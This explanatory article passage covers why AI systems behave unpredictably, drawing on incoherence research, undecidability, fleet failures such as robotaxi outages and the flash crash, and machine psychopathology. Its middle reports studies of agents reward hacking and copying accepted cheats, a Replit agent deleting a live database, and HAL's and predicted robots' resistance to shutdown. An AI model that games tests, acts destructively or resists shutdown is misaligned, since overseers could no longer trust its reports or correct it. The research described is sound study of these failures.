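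The team tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The main commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025 and since replaced. To study the effect of size, the team used families of open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters.

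Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared answers to the same question. The longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were right about equally often. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in most models.

Larger models were less error-incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence tended to rise with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. In the networks that imitated a search program, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance. From these results, they predicted that advanced AI would sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

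In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a very high error-incoherence but hardly ever goes wrong. He also pointed out that in the Gemma 3 model family, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions.

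In the LessWrong discussion of that post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their blog post. But they defended the finding on length as extremely robust. They also stressed that their measure describes what a model's remaining errors look like, which is separate from how its overall error changes as it becomes more capable.

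The two-machine example shows why a share can mislead. For a single task, the variance divided by the error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p,$$

so under squared error a machine's error-incoherence equals its success rate. If an engineer improved machine B from 80% to 99% on every task, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.99. Its outcome consistency would rise too, from 0.36 to 0.96. By any ordinary standard the machine would have become more predictable.

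For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic formula, which has a similar problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that if a model's most common answer is correct, this formula counts nearly all of its error as variance. Machine B would score close to 1 instead of 0.8. A model that gave the same answer eight times out of nine would score 1 if that answer was right, but only 0.125 if it was wrong.

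Graham and colleagues then applied four more familiar measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. Larger models gave more consistent answers, even where their error-incoherence was higher. These data therefore provide little support for the claim that more capable machines behave less predictably.

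The finding on length is harder to dismiss, because the two halves of the answers were about equally accurate. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. Many questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can. The experiment cannot rule this out. An unusually long run is also not necessarily a sign of failure. In the programming tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the number of steps in a run was only weakly related to its score.

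Newer models answer simple questions very consistently. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible with one another on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers had chosen questions with a clear meaning and, mostly, an obvious or important answer, so that a contradiction would be hard to excuse. These results do not conflict with the erratic programming runs, because a model can answer a simple question consistently and still make different mistakes each time it rewrites 500 lines of code.

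### Predicting a machine and understanding it

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report on military AI by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable to the extent that they can tell why it does it.

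Machine A can be predictable without being understandable. After a few test runs, its owner knows that it fails tasks three and seven but may not know why. With Machine B, engineers might trace the failures to random sampling between two nearly tied tokens. They would then understand the mechanism completely but still couldn't predict which attempt would fail.

Prediction from past runs works only while conditions stay the same. If the warehouse lays a new floor, the list of machine A's two bad tasks may no longer be right, and an owner who never learned the cause can't tell whether the floor matters. Understanding the cause helps most when conditions change like this. But an explanation can be plausible without helping anyone predict what the machine will do. The Replit agent's statement that it had panicked would not have helped Lemkin foresee the next deletion.

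### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Some unpredictability has a mathematical basis. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No single method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

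No checker can decide, for every control program, whether it will ever order the wheels to exceed 1.5 metres per second. For any program Q, one can write a control program that first runs Q with its outputs disconnected and then, if Q finishes, orders 3 metres per second. This control program breaks the speed limit if Q stops and obeys it if Q runs forever, so the checker would reveal whether Q stops. Since Q could be any program, this would contradict Turing's theorem.

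Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but an engineer can still prove something about one particular machine. If the last step of the robot's controller replaces every order above 1.5 metres per second with 1.5, no order will exceed that limit, whatever the neural network before that step produces. It is also possible to build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and an engineer can refuse to use any program that gets that result.

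The theorems assume unlimited memory, so they do not strictly apply to a real robot's computer. A computer with finite memory and fixed inputs must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a complete search would settle the question in principle. The search is infeasible in practice, because just 300 bits of memory have $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For most machines, the number of possibilities is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. This is also true of a neural network that processes one image. It always finishes, and running it shows what it does with that image, but nobody can run it on every image a camera might take.

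A proof about the program also doesn't cover the physical world. The robot can slide on a wet floor even if every command respects the speed limit.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a different argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could predict every decision of a more intelligent system, they could make the same decisions themselves. They would then be at least as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is more intelligent. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its goal.

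The argument covers only specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that other predictions are possible. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's next move but can be confident that the program will win and that it will move its bishops only diagonally. The argument also seems to assume that people predict by thinking alone. Someone who isn't especially intelligent could run a copy of the program first, with the same inputs, and see what it decides, as long as its arithmetic gives the same results each time. That works only if the inputs are known beforehand, which they seldom are for a machine that reacts to its surroundings.

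The argument has little force for the warehouse robot, because the robot does not outthink the staff. Its unexpected behavior comes from sampling, rounding and unfamiliar images. The argument matters more for an agent that plans better than its supervisors, because they can no longer judge a step by asking what they would have done. They can still limit what the agent can do. For example, they can keep it from deleting the live database by giving it no access, however unpredictable its reasoning is.

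## What changes when many machines act together?

A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle and waits for human help is a nuisance, but if two hundred do it in the same minute, the warehouse has to close. Each robot followed a cautious rule that would pass any test of a single machine. Machines can fail as a group because they share a flaw or depend on the same service, because their reactions to one another combine to cause harm, or because one copies another's misbehaviour.

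### One cause, many stopped cars

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten robots will fail each day, and the chance of more than 30 failing is less than one in a million. If every breakdown comes from a shared server, all 1,000 robots will fail together on one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days. Both fleets average ten breakdowns a day, and nobody could tell them apart by testing one robot, however long the test lasted.

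On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it should cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

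SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because one car could stop several times and Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

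Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, but invented figures can show how such a backlog forms. Say 800 cars share 20 operators, who need one minute per request. Normally each car needs help every two hours, which makes about seven requests a minute, and the operators can handle 20. During an outage, each car needs help after ten minutes of driving. The operators still release only 20 cars a minute, so about 200 cars are moving at any time ($20 \times 10$). The other 600 are stopped, each for about half an hour, whereas a car tested alone at a dark junction would have waited one minute.

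Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. His description is fair to the driving software, which got cars through thousands of junctions with dark traffic lights, but the rule about when to request help was also part of the system's design. Waymo has since changed that rule. The company told the city in March that it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars no longer need remote help at dark traffic lights.

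Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that stopping in a traffic lane to wait for help should not qualify. The San Francisco jams support his argument, because hundreds of cars stopping this way can block an ambulance even if a single stopped car adds little risk.

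### Later stoppages

A similar failure followed on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with the company's cloud service, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, including on ring roads. The report adds that other vehicles ran into some of them and that at least one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

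Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the reported explanation, a lost connection, remains unconfirmed. China suspended new robotaxi licences after the outage and resumed them in July. A national standard drafted in June would require a self-driving car to cope by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

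A storm that flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026 was a different common cause of failure for Waymo's fleet. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. The following week, the company paused rides in the Bay Area before the next storms arrived.

Shared software also changes how people have to respond to a fault. If a robotaxi strays into a roadworks zone, every car with the same software might do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake is little reason to distrust other drivers. California banned Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars entered work zones, which the state's regulator called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five US areas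 where it offered them.

### Sensible rules that combine badly

Machines can also fail together without any common fault. For example, 20 warehouse robots might each receive a traffic count once a minute and take the emptier of two aisles. This rule works well for one robot, but if all 20 follow it, they all move to the emptier aisle, jam it, and move back together a minute later. Researchers call a group pattern like this *emergent behaviour* because no rule in any single machine prescribes it.

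On 6 May 2010, something like this happened in the US stock market. The Dow Jones index, which follows 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered much of the loss, and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, which was published that September and is available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

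Traders were already nervous that afternoon. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, so it set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of 500 large companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official description quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*.

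Tying sales to volume was less prudent than it looked, because many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell the contracts on, largely to one another. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but each of these resales added to the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 contracts in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the rule means selling 4,500, even though demand has not grown.

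The official account, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other programs spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

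The official account is probably incomplete. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulating the same market that day with orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But the feedback between volume and selling did not depend on a manipulator. The selling program would have worked as intended in a test on an ordinary day, because the danger came from how other programs responded to its sales.

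### A cheat that spreads

The selling program and the traders affected one another only through prices and volume. Software agents that work in teams can read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's misbehaviour. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing it. For example, if a test checks that a program returns 7 for a certain input, an agent can write code that returns 7 for that input without calculating anything.

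Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis of each before running it. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions prohibited any trick to get past the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

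Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents saw whatever their teammates had produced, so a team with only honest work on record may have had a problem on which few agents would cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this by choosing how many accepted cheats the record contained.

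| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example had a large effect on all three models. The 44% in the first row is also far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced most of that gap to a single line that only teams received. It told agents that a solution would count as accepted once it passed the tests they could see. When he gave that line to agents without teammates, 30 of 68 cheated.

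Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the cheat also shows the agent a method that works, and changing the label doesn't remove that information. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Catching a bad solution therefore solves only part of the problem if a company leaves it where other agents can read it.

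Agents that had seen an accepted cheat could keep cheating even when the example was gone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

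Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between 94% and 4%, because agents working on a problem that is more prone to cheating are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours that cheat. The choice of problem clearly mattered, since no agent copied the cheat on a second problem, which accounted for 3,055 of the 9,167 agents in these networks.

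### Does variety help?

A fleet with two independent navigation programs would probably not lose every robot to one software bug. Variety helps less if all the robots depend on the same outside service. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so cars from a second company could have lost contact at the same moment. Variety also did not prevent the flash crash, in which many firms were running their own programs.

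Using a variety of machines could limit copying if some of them resist it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Suppose each cheating agent leads an average of 1.8 neighbours to cheat, so the number of cheats grows. If half the agents never copy and are spread evenly through the network, the average falls to 0.9 and the cheating tends to die out. This remains a prediction because Vaid's networks all used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

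An owner would also have to know which model resists copying cheats. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied them far more often than GPT-5.5. Resistance in one setting may not carry over to another, and the owner would have to test and repair each additional model.

### From simulated teams to working fleets

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest code could not pass. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, which predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The experiments are good evidence that an example of cheating can cause other agents to cheat, but readers can't use the percentages to predict how often this happens in a company's systems.

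Less controlled cases suggest that misbehaviour also spreads between agents outside experiments. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs and told them not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews another case, in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board. According to the review, agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it appears.

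These findings apply most directly to agents that read one another's work, such as stock agents with a common log. They have little bearing on robotaxis that don't imitate one another on the road, or on an attack that spreads between robots through a software flaw, which the person who found the Unitree G1 flaws said was possible. Simulation is more dependable for queues and traffic, where engineers know the rules each machine follows. The owner of 200 warehouse robots can simulate losing the server and count how many robots stop in the aisles. Nobody can write down the rule by which one language-model agent responds to another's work, so the owner of a team of these agents has to run the actual models together and let each see the others' graded work.

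## What is a psychological failure in a machine?

A robot that bumps into a shelf has made an error. If it then avoids that aisle for three weeks, even though the way is now clear, a person might call its behaviour a phobia. *Machine psychopathology* is the study of such lasting, patterned misbehaviour by analogy with human mental disorders. A psychological failure, in this sense, is a fault in how a machine ranks its goals, divides its computing time, draws conclusions or updates its stored information. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything. *The Irrational Machine* (2025), for example, calls a learning machine neurotic if it encodes past experiences, painful or pleasant, too strongly. Such a machine might give one collision more weight than a hundred clear runs.

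Atkinson made an early technical case for this field in 2015. He asked whether a real machine could fail in the same ways as the robots that run amok in stories. His answer was "probably not" for many of the stories and "probably yes" for a few.

### Why scarce computing time could cause new faults

The argument starts from the amount of computing that a choice requires. In principle, an autonomous machine picks its next action by comparing the expected benefits of all the possibilities. Suppose the warehouse robot has 20 carts to move and looks for the best order. There are

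$$20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$$

possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 77 years. With one more cart, it would need about 1,600. Better methods skip most of the orders, but in many planning problems the work can still grow exponentially with the number of jobs. The robot also lacks some of the relevant facts, and it can't be sure what an action will lead to when people and other robots react to it. People face the same limits.

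A machine therefore has to take shortcuts, such as looking only so many steps ahead, which is why its rationality is bounded. That argument is standard, but Atkinson adds his own conjecture that competition for limited time, memory and information is a principal source of fault modes that other automation does not have. A conveyor belt, for example, can't neglect one job in favour of another, because it has only one. He adds that an attacker who can create the right conditions might be able to cause such a fault deliberately. He reports no experiment and leaves it to later studies to find out which faults an attacker could induce, and how.

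Other computers can also run short of processing time, as Apollo 11's guidance computer did during the Moon landing, when unneeded radar signals took up part of its capacity. The main difference with an autonomous machine is that the content of an observation, such as a shape that might be a person, can change which task gets processing time.

### Attention and goals

Attention in a machine is the allocation of computing resources. The warehouse robot spends most of its computing time on its route, while background routines monitor for anything that calls for a new goal, such as a person in the aisle or a low battery. Atkinson calls these routines vigilance mechanisms. They must be able to interrupt other work to be useful, which makes them a weak point. If each check takes a tenth of a second and false alarms trigger eight checks a second, only a fifth of the time remains for everything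 else. The robot may then drive badly even though every check works correctly. Atkinson singles out faults of attention and vigilance as specific areas of risk.

Goals can also conflict. Guaranteeing that a planner finds every conflict in advance would take too much computing, so planners look only where conflicts seem likely. Atkinson lists five types of conflict, which he drew from a 1987 classification by the computer scientist Marc Luria. The warehouse examples in the table are invented.

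| Type of conflict | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised intent | An explicit goal clashes with a standing policy or an unstated intention | Told to empty dock four by noon, the robot parks carts in front of a fire exit |
| Violated defaults | The plan relies on a normal condition that the machine has not checked | The route assumes that a fire door is open |
| Unintended effects | In a new situation, the plan has effects that the machine's model leaves out | A route for low carts takes a tall load under a sprinkler pipe |
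| Expressed conflict | A person tells the machine that there is a conflict, with or without a reason | A worker tells the robot that two deliveries can't both go ahead |
| Effects cascade | Carrying out the plan causes a conflict elsewhere, which may cause others | A parked cart delays two robots, and their queue blocks a dock |

In a milder fault, which Atkinson calls indifference, the machine drops a person's order because other goals rank higher, it concludes that it can't do the job, or it classifies the order as irrelevant. A robot told to sweep the dock might never do so if a higher-priority delivery is always waiting, which would look like apathy to the staff.

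Self-motivated behaviour comes from goals that the machine generates for its own upkeep. A robot vacuum, for example, stops cleaning to recharge, as its designers intended. In 2015, Atkinson predicted that future rescue and battlefield robots would need a broader goal of self-preservation, and he warned that they could then put that goal ahead of an order to shut down.

A machine that ignores an order or resists a shutdown may seem self-aware. Atkinson attributes this impression to the observer's psychology, since a program that ranks goals can produce the same behaviour without self-awareness.

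### HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the five astronauts on board. Atkinson uses the story as his worked example of compromised intent. HAL's explicit goal, which has the highest priority, is to investigate a monolith at Jupiter. Its default policy is to protect the crew. When the two conflict during the mission, HAL relaxes the policy to save the goal. It can do this because it is certain that it can complete the mission without the crew.

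A planner can miss such a conflict before departure because its model lacks the causal link between the goal and the danger to the crew, or because the conflict lies further ahead than the planner searches. Its priorities may also allow it to relax a policy in conditions that nobody foresaw.

Some invented numbers show how little has to go wrong. Say a planner assigns 100 points to completing the mission and subtracts 60 for breaking the policy on crew safety. It estimates a 20% chance of success if the crew stays alive and interferes, and 90% if it works alone. The expected scores are

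$$\text{spare the crew: } 0.2 \times 100 = 20, \qquad \text{kill the crew: } 0.9 \times 100 - 60 = 30.$$

The planner picks the higher score. Its arithmetic is correct, and the designers are at fault because they entered a rule they considered absolute as a 60-point penalty. The choice depends as much on the machine's estimated chance of success as on the penalty. If it estimated only a 50% chance of succeeding without the crew, killing them would score −10, so the planner would let them live. An absolute rule would exclude killing the crew before any comparison, although two absolute rules can conflict and leave the planner with no permitted action.

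The film is less clear than this reading. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* recounts that HAL acts after it learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, which sounds like self-motivated behaviour. HAL's lines support both readings, because it mentions the importance of the mission and the planned disconnection almost together, and it couldn't investigate the monolith if it were disconnected. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the breakdown comes from a third conflict, between giving accurate information and keeping the mission's purpose secret. A real investigator would need the planner's records to choose between these explanations.

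Words such as "goal" and "conflict" can describe a machine's behaviour without implying that it has human intentions or malice. In the example above, the "decision to kill" is a comparison of 20 with 30. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) calls any machine an "intentional system" if people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was one, because a player who assumes that it "wants" to save its queen will predict its moves better than one who studies its circuits. But Dennett did not think that such minimal beliefs and desires quite amount to the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

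### Inference, planning and belief

A machine near the limit of its experience may also be too confident in a conclusion and then discount new data that would have corrected it. In the opposite error, which Atkinson calls the fallacy fallacy, a machine rejects a conclusion because it failed to find a proof. For example, a robot that finds no route to dock six within its time limit may record the dock as unreachable, although a longer search would have found one. Atkinson thought that few, if any, systems of his day distinguished between an unproven conclusion and a false one.

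*Solipsism* is his name for a machine that trusts its own inferences more than its sensors. Suppose the warehouse robot's map implies a chance of only 1 in 1,000 that a pallet is blocking an aisle. Each independent camera reading that shows a pallet should multiply the odds by some factor, depending on how reliable the camera is. If the software uses a factor of 100, two readings raise the probability to 91%:

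$$\frac{1}{999} \times 100^2 \approx 10 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the software gives the camera little weight and uses a factor of 2, it needs ten readings just to reach even odds ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), and by then the robot may have hit the pallet. Atkinson compares this to a person's detachment from reality and considers it dangerous when it undermines the rules people have imposed on the machine. Designers can't simply make the software give its sensors more weight, because a low weight also limits the effect of false signals.

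Failure to retract false beliefs is, in his words, the "most glaring" fault of its kind. A belief here is a stored statement that the software treats as true. Suppose the robot records that dock four is closed, and infers that its goods must go to dock six and that aisle six will therefore be busy all afternoon. When dock four reopens, the software has to withdraw the first statement and everything it derived from it, so it needs a record of which statements support which. Older logic programs often had no such record and could only add conclusions. This limitation is harmless in a program that judges every case separately, such as a simple credit card fraud detector, but not in a machine that builds up a picture of the world. The household robot in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation had a fault much like this, since it never rechecked the false identification in its map.

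An attacker who could change a machine's beliefs could indirectly cause any of the faults of goals. Atkinson thought an attacker could do this through training, because learning programs can give too much weight to recent or frequent examples. The attacker could also debate programs that accept or reject claims by weighing arguments, and might win with a clever fallacy. Today's language models are easier to mislead than Atkinson expected, because the planted request for a calendar entry needs no argument.

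Atkinson's main concern about planning is ethics. A machine with limited time and knowledge may not work out whom an action would harm, and nobody has written a complete and unambiguous ethical code. He adds that machines can come to deceive because deception works, as other researchers had shown in experiments with communicating robots. It would then be hard to tell whether a false report is a mistake or a lie.

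### Forecasts and premises

Atkinson's list mixes faults that engineers already knew with predictions. He expected any reader who had worked with planners to recognise compromised intent, and overgeneralisation was a classic problem in machine learning. Resistance to shutdown was a prediction, and he noted that some of the faults would require machines that monitor their own reasoning, which researchers were still trying to build. He was writing mainly about programs with explicit goals and logical rules, in which an engineer could find the two goals that conflicted. A neural network may show the same symptoms, but it has no explicit list of goals to inspect, so his explanation does not necessarily apply.

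The comparison with people rests on *functionalism*, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by the material it occurs in. Atkinson cites Hilary Putnam's version, which compares mental states to the states of a computing machine. If intelligence is a kind of computation, and the same computation can run on neurons or chips, then what is true of one intelligent system may also be true of another.

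That premise implies that the same computation would have the same faults in a brain and in a robot, but it gives no reason to think that a brain and a particular robot perform the same computation. For example, a calculator and a schoolchild can both get a sum wrong, the calculator by rounding and the child by forgetting to carry a digit. Atkinson himself calls the analogy imperfect and uses it as a guide to where faults might be found.

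### Modelling, diagnosis and treatment

Three years later, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) made a more ambitious proposal in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with human-like ability across most tasks.) They argued that AI was becoming too complex for formal analysis of which states a system can reach and whether an operator can steer it out of them. Psychologists, psychiatrists and criminologists study human misbehaviour at higher levels, where patterns are easier to recognise, rather than only neuron by neuron, and the three researchers suggested that AI safety could do the same.

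They proposed three lines of work. *Modelling* would describe machine disorders mathematically and reproduce them in simulations. *Diagnosis* would detect abnormal behaviour and then classify it using a catalogue like the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Diagnosticians could watch the machine, question it as a psychiatrist interviews a patient, or inspect its internal values, much as doctors use brain scans. *Treatment* would correct the behaviour while keeping the useful things the machine has learned, which a complete reset would erase. One treatment would retrain the machine in controlled situations, as in behavioural therapy. Another would adjust its reward signals from outside, as medication does for a patient. They warned that simply deleting a harmful memory could make a complex system behave worse.

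Some of these ideas need little psychiatry. Looking for statistical deviations from normal behaviour is already a common way to detect computer intrusions, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest it as a model. In a fleet, however, this method can miss a fault that every robot shares. If 200 robots share a network that makes all of them avoid an aisle for no good reason, no robot deviates from the rest. An engineer would need a standard for correct behaviour, not just an average.

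They also adopt four signs by which clinicians recognise a disorder: deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger. An observer can measure deviance, dysfunction and danger in a machine, but including distress invites the objection that it implies machines suffer. *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) describes chatbots that told elaborate stories of trauma when researchers addressed them as therapy clients. But a model that has learned from people's writing can produce such stories whether or not it has feelings. An engineer can diagnose dysfunction or danger without settling that question, so the practical part of the proposal still works if distress is left out.

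In 2018, most psychological failures in machines were speculative. Axios' *AI might need a therapist, too* described the more complex disorders, such as depression in robots, as "just thought experiments". Its example of a simpler problem was a cleaning robot that gets a reward each time it finishes tidying, and therefore keeps making messes to clean up. An engineer could explain and fix this behavior, known as reward hacking, without drawing on psychiatry.

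### The Snake player

The same three researchers tested one disorder, addiction, in a program that learns by trial and error. Their starting point was a theory of human addiction that David Redish published in 2004. In this theory, the brain keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward each situation leads to. After each step it computes an error $\delta$, the difference between what it got and what it had estimated, and corrects the estimate by a fraction $\nu$ of that error:

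$$V \leftarrow V + \nu\,\delta.$$

Ordinary learning stops when the error reaches zero. If a situation leads to a reward of 10 and the learning rate $\nu$ is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and levels off at 10. Redish hypothesized that a drug such as cocaine creates a positive error that learning can't cancel. If the drug always keeps the error $\delta$ at 2 or more, each dose raises the estimate by at least 0.2. After 1,000 doses the estimate would be at least 200 higher, however little good the drug had done, and the learner would choose the drug over everything else.

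Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) modified the video game Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The player steers a growing snake around a grid and loses when it hits a wall or itself. In their version, played on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, a normal seed earned 20 points and lengthened the snake by one cell. A "drug" earned more points immediately but lengthened the snake by several cells, which made survival harder. The paper defines addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the total score.

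Behzadan and colleagues compared three versions of the game and repeated the training 20 times for each. In the baseline version, the drug had no effect. In the second, it was worth 1.5 seeds and added 4 cells, and in the third, it was worth 6 seeds and added 8 cells. The programs trained without an active drug scored clearly higher. The others settled into a mediocre way of playing and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference between drugs and seeds was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these programs may just have got stuck in a poor strategy, which more exploration during training could fix.

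There are further reasons to read the result cautiously. Part of the gap in scores may come from the game and not from anything like craving, because a snake that ran into a drug by accident became 4 or 8 cells longer in the two drug versions and no longer in the baseline. The paper also derives a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour,

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0,$$

where $k$ is the drug's reward in seeds, $\gamma$ is the weight the program gives to a reward one step later (0.9), $n$ is the width of the grid and $L_0$ is the snake's starting length (4). The paper presents the third version as meeting this condition. With $k = 6$, however, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so addictive behaviour could still occur, but the experiment did not test the guarantee.

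A harder problem is that the paper's definition of addiction could include a program whose learning rule works perfectly, whereas addiction in a person usually means that learning has gone wrong. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value. Because its designers made it discount later rewards this heavily, a program with accurate estimates might be right to take the drug by the measure it was trained to maximise, even if this lowered the final score. The game also lacks the uncancellable error central to Redish's theory. The experiment shows that a badly chosen reward can hold back a learning program, which supports the analogy only weakly.

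### Psychopathia Machinalis

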